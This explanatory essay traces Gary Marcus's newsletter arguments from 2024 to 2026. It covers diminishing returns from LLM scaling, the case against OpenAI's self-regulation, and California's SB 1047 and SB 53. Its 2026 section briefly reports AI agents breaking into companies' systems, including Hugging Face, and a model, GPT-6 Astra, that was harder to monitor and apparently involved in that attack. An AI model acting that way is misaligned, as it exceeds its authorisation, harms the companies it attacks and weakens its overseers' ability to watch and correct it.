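# Gary Marcus's newsletter "Marcus on AI," 2024 to 2025: scaling, OpenAI, regulation and the AGI bets

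## The newsletter and its 2024 claim that scaling was running out

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. His early research was on how children learn language. He later founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. His books about the mind and artificial intelligence include *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) and *Rebooting AI*, written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Since May 2022 he has written "Marcus on AI," a newsletter on Substack. It is mostly about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and similar systems, which learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it. Marcus thinks the industry has bet far too much on LLMs.

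The newsletter, then called "The Road to AI We Can Trust," began as a reply to a Twitter thread by Nando de Freitas, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind at the time. De Freitas had declared that AI was "all about scale now" and that "The Game is Over!" Scaling means giving a model more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), more training data and more computing power. De Freitas thought that this, with some engineering to make it efficient and safe, would be enough for human-level AI. In the first issue, *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* (2022), Marcus granted that the new systems were impressive but listed elementary errors they still made (one image generator had trouble with "a red cube on top of a blue cube"). He called it "sheer inductive folly" to suppose that a strategy that had solved a few problems would solve them all.

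### What a scaling law says

De Freitas's confidence had a measured regularity behind it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes at OpenAI and recorded the loss of each, a number that is high when the model gives little probability to the word that actually comes next. Loss fell smoothly as models, data and compute grew. A recent textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), writes the general form as

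$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is compute, $L_{\infty}$ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below (text is partly unpredictable), $A$ is a constant, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the loss falls.

The exponent is small. For compute, Kaplan and colleagues found about 0.050, using a version of the formula without the floor. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, an 11 percent reduction, and the next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11 percent. Halving the loss would take $2^{20}$ times the compute, or roughly a million times as much. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale." They also expected the curve to level off eventually, and they left open whether a lower loss would mean better performance on the tasks people care about.

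Marcus had attacked the argument built on these curves two months before the newsletter started, in an essay for the magazine Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. He saw "serious holes in the scaling argument." He argued that scale improves the prediction of words, which he did not consider comprehension. He also argued that the scaling laws, like Moore's law for computer chips, are observations that may stop holding, unlike the law of gravity. He cited work on models larger than GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model, in which scaling had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and he suggested that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by wishing for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic."

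In a later interview with Leah Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Marcus said that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in that essay. Kaplan and colleagues had applied it to scaling two years earlier. The slip matters mainly because much of the later quarrel is about whether diminishing returns were news.

### Even numbers and odd numbers

The essay also drew on an objection that Marcus had been making since *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). He trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, and showed them only even numbers. A table in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, gives an example in which the training items are 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with itself, and the test item is 1111. A person who sees the pattern answers 1111. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically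 on odd ones. Every correct answer in training ended in 0, so nothing pushed the last output unit towards 1, and the natural answer for such a network is 1110. That answer follows from the rule "copy even numbers and subtract one from odd ones," which fits the training items as well as copying does but isn't the rule that people infer.

Researchers now call the general problem distribution shift, meaning that the cases a model meets in use differ from those it trained on. Marcus sometimes makes the reach of his 1998 result sound clearer than it is. His proof covers two network designs of the period and does not directly address the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's LLMs. For the newer models he relies on experiments, such as an October 2024 paper by six Apple researchers which, he told Hoffmann, showed basically the same thing. Kaplan and colleagues provide some evidence the other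 way. They trained their models on web pages and tested them on books and Wikipedia. The models did worse on the unfamiliar text by a roughly constant amount, but kept improving as they grew. This is a mild test, though, because web pages resemble Wikipedia much more than even numbers resemble odd ones.

Marcus's remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Given the rule x = y + 2, a program returns the right x for any y, even one unlike any it has processed before, which the copying networks could not do. Marcus wants to combine the two because rules alone have done badly at recognising images and speech, where networks excel. The Nautilus essay cites two examples to follow: AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which joined a network to a search through a tree of possible moves, and AlphaFold2, which predicts the structure of proteins. It also describes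 a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, whose map changes with every game, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one.

### The April 2024 post

By the spring of 2024 the newsletter was making a more specific claim, that progress in LLMs was slowing. On 9 April Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor with a widely read newsletter, opened *What just happened, what is happening next* (2024) by saying that the best current estimates "show capabilities doubling" every 5 to 14 months. Marcus replied within days in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*.

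He began with Mollick's source, and he was right about it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much compute a model needed to reach a fixed level of performance. That amount halved about every 8 months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a finding about efficiency. Halving the compute needed is equivalent to doubling the compute available, which lowers the loss by about 3 percent with Kaplan's exponent. Nobody would call that a doubling of capability. Marcus added that the data were mostly old, with none from 2024. But the study doesn't support his claim that scaling was running out either. It measures only the first stage of training, leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning and better prompting, and contains no sign of a slowdown.

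Marcus looked to benchmarks for evidence of a slowdown. OpenAI had just published a chart showing its latest model, GPT-4 Turbo, modestly ahead of a recent predecessor on a range of tests. He disliked that the chart left out older models, so he made a longer plot himself. He used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, for which he could find scores going back to GPT-2. The line rises steeply from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, but hardly at all from there to GPT-4 Turbo, 13 months later. He called this "tentative evidence."

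He also acknowledged the obvious difficulty that a model already doing well has little room to show improvement, since nobody can score above 100 percent on an exam and a flawed exam may have a practical ceiling nearer 95. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Marcus's "gut sense" was that MMLU still had room, but he looked for a test without this problem and chose Connections, a New York Times puzzle in which players sort sixteen words into four groups. He guessed that bright people get 90 percent or more, and no model came close. The scores, which Lech Mazur had gathered, rose sharply from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 but only modestly from GPT-4 to two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. A last chart showed five to seven models from different developers clustered around GPT-4's level, with none decisively ahead.

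Connections does answer the worry about ceilings, but the post's choice of models is still a weakness. GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, almost three years later, so 13 months without a comparable jump would be expected even if nothing had changed. More importantly, an argument about scaling should plot performance against compute, and Marcus plotted it against successive releases. OpenAI sold GPT-4 Turbo as a faster and cheaper GPT-4. Marcus wrote that he had "always suspected" it of being a failed GPT-5. The small gain would matter a lot if he were right, but he gave no evidence. The bunching of rival models is also ambiguous. It could mean that everyone had reached the same ceiling, or that everyone had by then spent about as much as OpenAI had spent on GPT-4.

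So the plots were evidence against Mollick's claim of continuous rapid doubling, which was their stated target, but they could not show whether progress had hit a wall or only paused between generations. The post also fits poorly with the 2022 essay. Marcus wrote in the post that "we all know" GPT-4 was vastly better than GPT-3, which means that the largest improvement of the period came a year after he had suggested that returns were already diminishing. He now wrote that the wall he had warned about in 2022 "may finally be approaching."

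### Leaks, and Gwern's answer

In November 2024 people inside the industry began to say, as Marcus had, that scaling was running out. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said on a podcast that the labs kept adding graphics processors at the same rate and were "not getting the intelligent improvements at all out of it." Amir Efrati, an editor at the technology publication The Information, wrote that OpenAI's unreleased Orion model (released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5) "shows how GPT improvements are slowing down." Marcus reported this under the headline *CONFIRMED: LLMs have indeed reached a point of diminishing returns*.

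"Confirmed" was too strong a word for an investor's remark and an editor's summary of a report, neither of which included a measurement. Bloomberg, in a passage quoted on the economics blog Econlib, offered slightly more evidence. It reported that Orion had missed OpenAI's targets and done poorly on coding questions unlike those in its training, and that two other leading companies were also getting less than they had hoped from expensive new models. The coding failure is at least the kind that Marcus's distribution-shift argument predicts.

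Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who had followed scaling closely for years, gave the most useful reply in the comments under that Econlib post. Gwern pointed out that severe diminishing returns were nothing new: "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." The power laws quantify them, and the labs had used those laws to plan their models. A model would be news if it did "worse than extrapolation of the known scaling power laws," in the words of the subtitle of *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*.

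Gwern thought the rumours might point to something like this but were too vague to tell. The training runs might have had technical problems, or the models might have learned less than the curve predicted. The models might also have predicted text as well as forecast without doing better on reasoning tests, or done better on the tests without users finding them more useful. Or the labs might not have scaled enough. Each earlier GPT generation had taken about a hundred times the compute of the one before, and a shortage of large data centres seemed to have delayed the next such step. The scaling law predicts only a subtle and perhaps disappointing gain from ten times GPT-4's compute. The possibility that the labs had not scaled enough also undercuts the April plots, which include no model known to have had a hundred times GPT-4's compute.

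Gwern's list shows that "wall" could mean several things. It can mean that error falls more slowly than the fitted law predicted, that models stop getting better at things people want done, or that scaling alone will never produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people can. Marcus has said he founded the newsletter on this last claim, in a passage that Mind Matters News quotes in *Bigger computers do not just start acting like minds*. The three claims are largely independent. A model could match the predicted curve while its users notice no difference, or fall below the curve while a new training method makes it far more useful, and neither result would show whether scaling alone can reach AGI. The leaks were weak evidence about the predicted curve, and the April plots were evidence about useful ability. Marcus's main argument for the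 AGI claim is still the one about even and odd numbers, and a disappointing Orion adds only a little to it.

### A second way to scale

Defenders of scaling also argued that progress now came from using more computing power to answer each question, known as inference-time or test-time compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem in a long stretch of intermediate text before it answers, and that does better on hard mathematics and science questions the longer it works. In December the company announced a stronger successor, o3. On 19 November Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the company's Ignite conference that "we are seeing the emergence of a new scaling law." In the same speech he said that scaling laws "are not physical laws" and compared them to Moore's law, much as Marcus had in 2022. Marcus took this as a concession,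 but in the longer quotation on the blog New Savanna, Nadella welcomed the scepticism because he expected it to "motivate more innovation."

Marcus responded with *A new AI scaling law shell game*. He wrote that one scaling law had suddenly become three, covering initial training, further training, and the time a model spends on a problem (test-time compute). He expected the new ones to run out like the old one. He also thought test-time compute was inherently expensive and its benefits inconsistent. OpenAI's own results showed o1 doing no better than GPT-4 on some tasks, and he guessed that the method worked best in closed domains like mathematics, where a developer can generate large amounts of reliable training data. His main complaint was that "scaling," which had once meant that one could predict a model's performance from its data and compute precisely enough to justify spending billions,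 now meant "I think it will get better, not sure how much."

Marcus has a point, since a company that raises money on a forecast and then changes what it is forecasting gives its investors reason to complain. But the old law did not predict what Marcus says it did. It predicted loss, and Kaplan and colleagues expressly left open how lower loss would affect performance on useful tasks. Nor did it predict the "exponential" gains he describes. Under a power law, roughly steady gains require exponentially more resources. Marcus also used the word "scaling" somewhat loosely. Earlier that month, in *CONFIRMED*, he had defined it as adding data and compute "without making fundamental architectural changes." As far as outsiders could tell, o1 was a familiar kind of language model with more training and more time to work, so by that definition its gains came from scaling.

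Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl took a position between the two camps that December in *Is AI progress slowing down?*. They had long doubted that scaling would continue indefinitely, but they found "very little new information" behind the sudden change of mood. They thought inference scaling was real and would probably bring rapid gains in the short term, but they expected those gains to be unpredictable and uneven across domains. They agreed with Marcus about the unevenness but clearly disagreed with him about whether useful ability had stopped growing.

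On 19 February 2025, Marcus made the case to business readers in a Fortune essay, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. He wrote that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the premise that more data and more chips would produce AGI, and that "pure scaling" had failed to do so. The word "pure" excludes models like o1, which also use test-time compute. Marcus now conceded that test-time compute was "the next big thing" and would help for a while on some kinds of problems, chiefly the mathematics and coding that every company was using to demonstrate it.

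The essay's evidence is mixed. The news that the payments company Klarna had cooled on AI, and that the makers of a wearable AI pin had sold their business, has very little bearing on scaling. Grok 3 is a better case because there is a figure for its compute. Elon Musk's company xAI had trained it with 15 times as much as Grok 2. Marcus found that it still made things up, including an earthquake in Billings, Montana, and could not label the parts of a bicycle. But Kaplan's exponent implies a loss about 13 percent lower for 15 times the compute, and a model that matches that forecast exactly will still make many mistakes. Grok 3's errors therefore show that this much scaling does not cure unreliability, but not that scaling has started to yield less than the forecast. Nobody had AGI in February 2025, but Musk's own forecast date, the end of that year, had not yet come.

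### Newton's charge

The journalist Casey Newton thought the argument distracted people from what was already happening in AI. In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in his newsletter Platformer on 5 December 2024, he divided critics of AI into those who believe that it "is fake and sucks" and those who believe that it is real and dangerous. He associated the first view with Marcus, though he admitted that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly." Such sceptics, he wrote, focused on what AI did badly while its builders kept extending what it could do. He pointed to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, and to prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had failed when Marcus tried them but that GPT-4 answered correctly. The blogger Scott Alexander had made the same point in 2022, in an exchange that continued in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. He argued that Marcus lists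 a model's failures, most of them are gone in the next model, and Marcus then finds new ones.

Marcus told Newton by email that the newer models had probably trained on his published examples, and that they "often get THE EXACT EXAMPLES" right while failing on slight variations. The next day he published *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. In a passage that Mind Matters News (2024) reprinted, he wrote that none of the general weaknesses he and Davis had identified in GPT-3's causal, physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning had been "remotely robustly solved."

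This is a reasonable distinction, and anyone can test it by writing fresh variations on the old prompts. But in drawing it, Marcus concedes more than his tone suggests. In the earlier exchange with Alexander, he had already accepted that the probability of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If that probability keeps rising on fresh examples too, "not robustly solved" will eventually describe a failure rate that many users can accept, and Marcus did not say what rate would count as solved. Newton's user numbers count against the April post's suggestion that LLMs "may never be ready for prime time," though they are not evidence about scaling curves.

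The accusation of false comfort fits some of Marcus's readers better than it fits him. Someone who reads in the newsletter that the technology is about to fizzle out may well stop worrying about it, as Newton feared. Marcus himself was still worried and wanted the United States to create a dedicated AI regulator. Newton agreed with him on this in the same article.

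## The case against OpenAI's self-regulation: Sam Altman, Taming Silicon Valley and SB 1047

On 16 May 2023 Marcus testified to a Senate subcommittee beside Sam Altman and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and withdraw the licence from any developer that broke its safety standards. Marcus also wanted an agency, and wanted independent scientists to review AI systems before wide release. He told the senators that Altman's sincerity about the dangers was obvious to anyone sitting next to him.

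Senator Josh Hawley disliked the idea of an agency because agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate," and he asked why Congress should not simply let people sue AI companies. Marcus wanted both lawsuits and an agency. He answered that litigation can take a decade or more, and that existing law had gaps. Nobody knew, for example, how copyright applied to AI, or whether Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, covered a chatbot's output. Marcus reprinted the exchange three years later in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026).

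Within a year Marcus had stopped believing Altman was sincere. He has since argued that OpenAI broke its public promises, that a company with such a record cannot regulate itself, and that outsiders must therefore regulate it.

### The charges and the replies

The argument took shape in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a commercial subsidiary, and the board's job was to put the mission ahead of the investors. Two days later, as investors pressed for Altman's return, Fortune (2023) reported that Marcus "feels sick to his stomach." Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

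OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the company announced that the firm had found the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety or finances, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal." This cleared him to stay but did not establish that the board had been wrong to distrust him. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders could not check how the lawyers had weighed the evidence.

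Marcus set out his charges that May in *What should we learn from OpenAI’s mistakes and broken promises?* and made much the same case in the Guardian in August. The charges vary in strength. He accused OpenAI of giving ChatGPT a voice like Scarlett Johansson's after she had refused to lend hers. OpenAI withdrew the voice but said it had hired a different actress before approaching Johansson. OpenAI had made no promise about this, though other charges concern things that Altman or the company had told the public.

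One of Marcus's complaints concerns Altman's statement to Senator John Kennedy at the 2023 hearing that he had no equity in OpenAI. Marcus accepts that Altman held none directly, but objects that he failed to mention his ownership of a venture fund, the OpenAI Startup Fund, or his indirect stake in OpenAI through the start-up investor Y Combinator. OpenAI said that Altman's ownership of the fund was a temporary legal arrangement with no financial interest attached, and ended it in spring 2024. It described the Y Combinator investment as small. Altman's answer was incomplete, though the amounts look minor. Marcus's related worry seems more serious: Altman also had stakes in companies that might do business with OpenAI, and his answer didn't cover those.

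The charge about safety research is stronger. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "Superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. (Marcus writes "20% of its efforts," which is more than OpenAI promised.) In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Five people familiar with the team's work supported his account in Fortune (2024) and said the shortage had worsened after the fight over Altman's dismissal. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The four years had not run out, but OpenAI dissolved the team that same month and never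 published figures showing that it was on course to keep the promise.

Marcus attributed these and other departures to fears about safety. Leike's stated reasons fit that explanation, but Sutskever said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely. He had been more critical in private. In April 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation of memos that Sutskever had written before Altman's dismissal. One memo begins with a list of Altman's alleged patterns of behaviour, the first of which is "Lying." Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, had written in his own notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

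Amodei and Sutskever now run competitors of OpenAI, so their accounts call for some caution, though neither wrote for publication. Altman disputes parts of the story. The New Yorker, in passages quoted by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*, describes a pact under which Altman would resign as chief executive if Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, both thought it necessary. All three men confirmed the pact, which did not help Sutskever when he tried to remove Altman in 2023. Altman denied offering it in exchange for the job, and Brockman called it informal and "purely altruistic."

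OpenAI conceded most on its exit agreements. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox in May 2024 that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that the clause should not have existed, and that he had not known about it. The company dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises. Marcus noted the apology but pointed out that Altman had signed the incorporation papers that made the clawbacks possible. The clause also matters to the rest of Marcus's argument, because his other charges rest largely on what former employees were willing to say, and the threat to their shares gave OpenAI much control over that evidence.

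### Lobbying and the nonprofit

Marcus also charged Altman with asking for regulation in public while working against it in private. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act, arguing that regulators should not treat general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. In August 2024 the company opposed California's SB 1047, saying that rules for the most advanced models should come from Washington. A company can favour regulation and still dislike a particular bill, so neither case proves bad faith. Altman's Senate testimony in May 2025 is harder to explain that way. He warned against letting regulation slow American AI down, as Fortune (2025) reported, and said that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The licensing agency he had proposed to senators in 2023 would have required something very similar.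 He may have changed his mind sincerely, with competition from China now the main subject of such hearings, but senators could no longer rely on his earlier testimony.

Marcus observed that OpenAI's tax filing of November 2023 still described its aim as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return," although it owed Microsoft almost half of any profits. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have lost control of the business. OpenAI argued that it could not raise enough capital otherwise.

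In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal authority over the charity, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring closed that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and owns about 26 percent of it, slightly less than Microsoft. The cap on investors' returns is gone, and largely the same people sit on both boards. Marcus was right that the original arrangement would not last, but nonprofit control, its central feature, survived at least formally. This is also better evidence for outside rules than most of his list, because two officials had the power to block the plan and the company changed it.

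Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, sued the company, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. The 2026 trial made internal documents public, including an October 2022 email from Altman to the board, which Willison reproduces on his blog. Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, partly because doing so "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded." Marcus had long complained that OpenAI used the word "open" to its advantage. The email shows that, in this case, Altman saw openness partly as a way to hinder competitors. It does not show that he broke a promise, and a model released for that reason would have been just as useful to the public.

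Even the well-supported charges do not quite justify Marcus's conclusion that the whole industry needs rules. One untrustworthy company would justify replacing its chief executive or enforcing charity law better, but industry-wide rules require a reason to think other companies would behave similarly. Marcus took that reason from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. They wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Their successors on the board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, rejected their account of OpenAI and cited the WilmerHale review. But that review had examined the dismissal, and it could not settle whether a board without legal backing can restrain a company that needs investors' money.

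Marcus also still had to answer Hawley's objection about capture, and he acknowledged the danger. He wrote that "regulatory capture is the default," that most governments lack the expertise, and that "without independent scientists in the loop, with a real voice, we are lost." He put his remaining hope in citizens.

### Taming Silicon Valley

That hope is the theme of *Taming Silicon Valley*, which MIT Press published in September 2024. The book starts with the defects and dangers of current AI, then describes how technology companies influence public opinion and government, and ends with the policies that Marcus thinks citizens should insist on. He lists a dozen immediate threats, including political disinformation, market manipulation, defamation, fake sexual images, cybercrime, help in making biological weapons, discrimination and damage to the environment. None requires an especially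 intelligent machine, and several are worse because the machine is unreliable, which connects the book to his argument about scaling.

In one excerpt Marcus also complains that developers took much of their training data without paying its creators, and that an OpenAI contractor paid workers in Kenya less than two dollars an hour to screen deeply disturbing material. Another excerpt, *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (2024), comes from the part of the book on influence, and its title is fairly typical of the book's tone.

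The policy section makes eight suggestions, "from data rights to layered AI oversight to meaningful tax reform," according to the website of Marcus's speakers' agency, Leigh Bureau. Data rights would mean that companies ask people's permission and pay them before training on their work. Layered oversight would combine checks before release with audits afterwards, and the tax changes would reward companies for AI that benefits society. Marcus also wants companies to disclose what they train on and pay for the harm they cause, and he wants a dedicated national agency and international coordination to oversee them. He considers the epilogue the most important part because in it he asks readers to organise and put pressure on politicians who would otherwise hear mainly from lobbyists.

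Kirkus Reviews gave the book a star, its mark for books of special merit, and called it "a significant entry" in the literature on AI. In *AI in the Crosshairs*, a review for the Washington Free Beacon, Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute quoted Marcus's remark that AI "is almost always harder than people think" and wished that Marcus had been as humble about AI policy. Rosen would rather have industry associations write enforceable guidelines. These associations might well know more than a government office, but their members would be the same companies whose promises Marcus no longer believes, and Rosen would need to explain who would make them enforce a rule that costs them money. In *Book Commentary*, for the Arts Fuse, Jeremy Ray Jewell objected that regulations of the kind Marcus proposes would in practice further disenfranchise ordinary people. An agency that listened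 mostly to large companies could do that, and Marcus's only real protection against it is the public pressure he is trying to create.

### What SB 1047 would have done

A California bill tested that pressure while the book was at the printer. State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train, roughly five times outside estimates for GPT-4, and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered expensive modified versions of such models.

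SB 1047 would have required a developer to write and follow a safety plan, protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and pay for yearly outside audits. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued for violations. Other provisions protected whistleblowers, planned a public computing cluster, and made data centres check the identity of large customers. *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, called it "a sweeping bill" whatever its supporters claimed, and complained that the public had seriously debated only the liability provisions.

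Legislators weakened the bill in August 2024. Marcus described the changes in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, which opens "Thursday broke my heart." Developers no longer had to certify their safety testing under penalty of perjury. They had to take "reasonable care" to prevent serious harm, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause it. The amendments replaced a proposed new agency with a smaller supervisory board. They also stopped the attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices alone before a disaster. Marcus concluded that the state could basically use the bill only "after something really bad happens." He slightly overstated this, because the attorney general could still ask a court to stop an imminent threat to public safety.

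Marcus supported SB 1047 even after it was weakened, because he thought the threat of liability might make companies think harder before releasing something. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, had told him that ordinary negligence law already applied to AI developers but could not deter people who did not know about it. Marcus also valued the bill's protection for whistleblowers, as he still had OpenAI's exit agreements in mind. His most important reason was political. He thought that if the bill failed, everyone would conclude that "Big Tech always wins," and later attempts at regulation would suffer.

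None of these reasons depends on AGI being close. But a reader commented under the post that by passing a law written for catastrophes, the state would endorse the companies' own advertising, because the law assumed that language models had, or would soon have, far greater abilities than they did. Marcus has spent years attacking that advertising. His best reply would be that people can support a safety law without predicting the harm it guards against, and that current models could help an incompetent attacker even though they are nowhere near general intelligence. But the more firmly he insists that the models are unreliable, the less urgent a law against half-billion-dollar disasters seems compared with one against, say, deepfakes. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from California, made that point in opposing the bill. Marcus partly agreed with her and wanted further laws for the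 other harms.

### The opponents and the veto

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the best-known case against the bill in Fortune. She argued that it would punish developers for misuse they could not predict, hurt universities and small companies, and discourage open models, which anyone can download and modify. Marcus replied in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, that the bill required reasonable safeguards against a few severe harms and did not require anyone to foresee every use. He added that a company that could spend $100 million training one model was "not exactly 'little-tech.'" As he understood it, the latest version did not require developers to be able to shut down open models that had left their control.

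He was right about small companies and probably about shutdown. His letter gave a weaker answer to the worry about open models. Under the amended bill, a copy that someone else modified for less than $10 million would still have counted as the original developer's for some purposes, so a company publishing a model had to consider what strangers might do with it. Supporters could say this was intended, because nobody can recall a dangerous model after release. But it would have made publishing large models riskier for reasons that had little to do with the publisher's own carelessness. An *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill called it "fraught with unintended consequences."

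Scientists and AI workers disagreed about the bill. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in Fortune (2024) that he too would prefer federal rules, but that gridlock in Congress made state action "indispensable." The theorist Scott Aaronson, just back from two years' leave at OpenAI, endorsed the bill in *In Support of SB 1047*. The legislature passed it by large majorities, and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed letters supporting it, according to Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*.

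Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security," when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting or for important decisions, and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He said he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

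Size is a crude measure of danger, and it becomes cruder as developers build more capable models with the same compute. But the alternative Newsom implied, covering smaller models too, would have burdened the start-ups and universities that other opponents wanted to protect. Mowshowitz, who published the veto message with his own comments, thought Newsom had also exaggerated the bill's burden. In his reading, the required safeguards were mostly to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

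That is close to what California enacted a year later. Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025. It uses the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, but reserves most duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, report on new models at release, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It contains no general duty of reasonable care, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory outside audit. For Marcus's purposes, its main value is that the state can punish a company for breaking its published plan, which it could not do with the 2023 promise of computing power. However, a company can satisfy this requirement by publishing a modest plan and following it.

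### Marcus in 2026

By autumn 2026, AI agents had broken into the systems of real companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face, and prominent people in the industry were issuing grim warnings. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, responded by asking the laboratories to regulate themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said.

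Marcus argued against that view in *Sam Altman says trust me* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra although it was harder to monitor than its predecessor and seemed to have been involved in the Hugging Face attack. He had "zero confidence" that Altman would do the right thing, which was "precisely why we need federal regulations." He compared trusting OpenAI to regulate itself to letting cigarette companies make their own safety decisions. He endorsed the framework for an AI law by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, and the next day he praised Hawley for supporting both liability and regulation, a combination the senator had seemed to doubt in 2023. He repeated on television that self-regulation was "not enough," in the words of a PBS News (2026) headline. According to Moriarty (2026), he also told Fox Business that the White House's safety frameworks were insufficient.

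California was moving toward his position. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in November 2026 state leaders proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, which would go well beyond SB 53. The state also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026).

In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Marcus opposed a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban AI that equals or exceeds human abilities. He could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but thought a permanent ban by the United States alone would leave the country behind and neglect harms already happening. He preferred wording by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, which would let companies build more powerful and autonomous systems only after convincing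 "a capable independent authority" that they could control them.

Marcus's position on the main points has hardly changed since the hearing. He still wants an agency, independent experts and liability. Aguirre's wording mostly moves the check from before release to before development. Marcus's opinion of Altman has changed completely, but the scheme Marcus now favours, in which an outside authority must approve the most capable systems, is close to the one Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023.

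## The reaction to GPT-5 and the dispute over what later progress shows

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. At the livestreamed launch, Altman said that GPT-3 had been like a high school student and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, perhaps like a college student. He said that talking to GPT-5 was like talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything." Marcus responded the same day with *GPT-5 hot take*. He saw good progress on many fronts and liked the price. But he noted that at least two of OpenAI's charts had bars that did not match their numbers, and that the livestream had left out a test on which GPT-5 trailed xAI's Grok 4.

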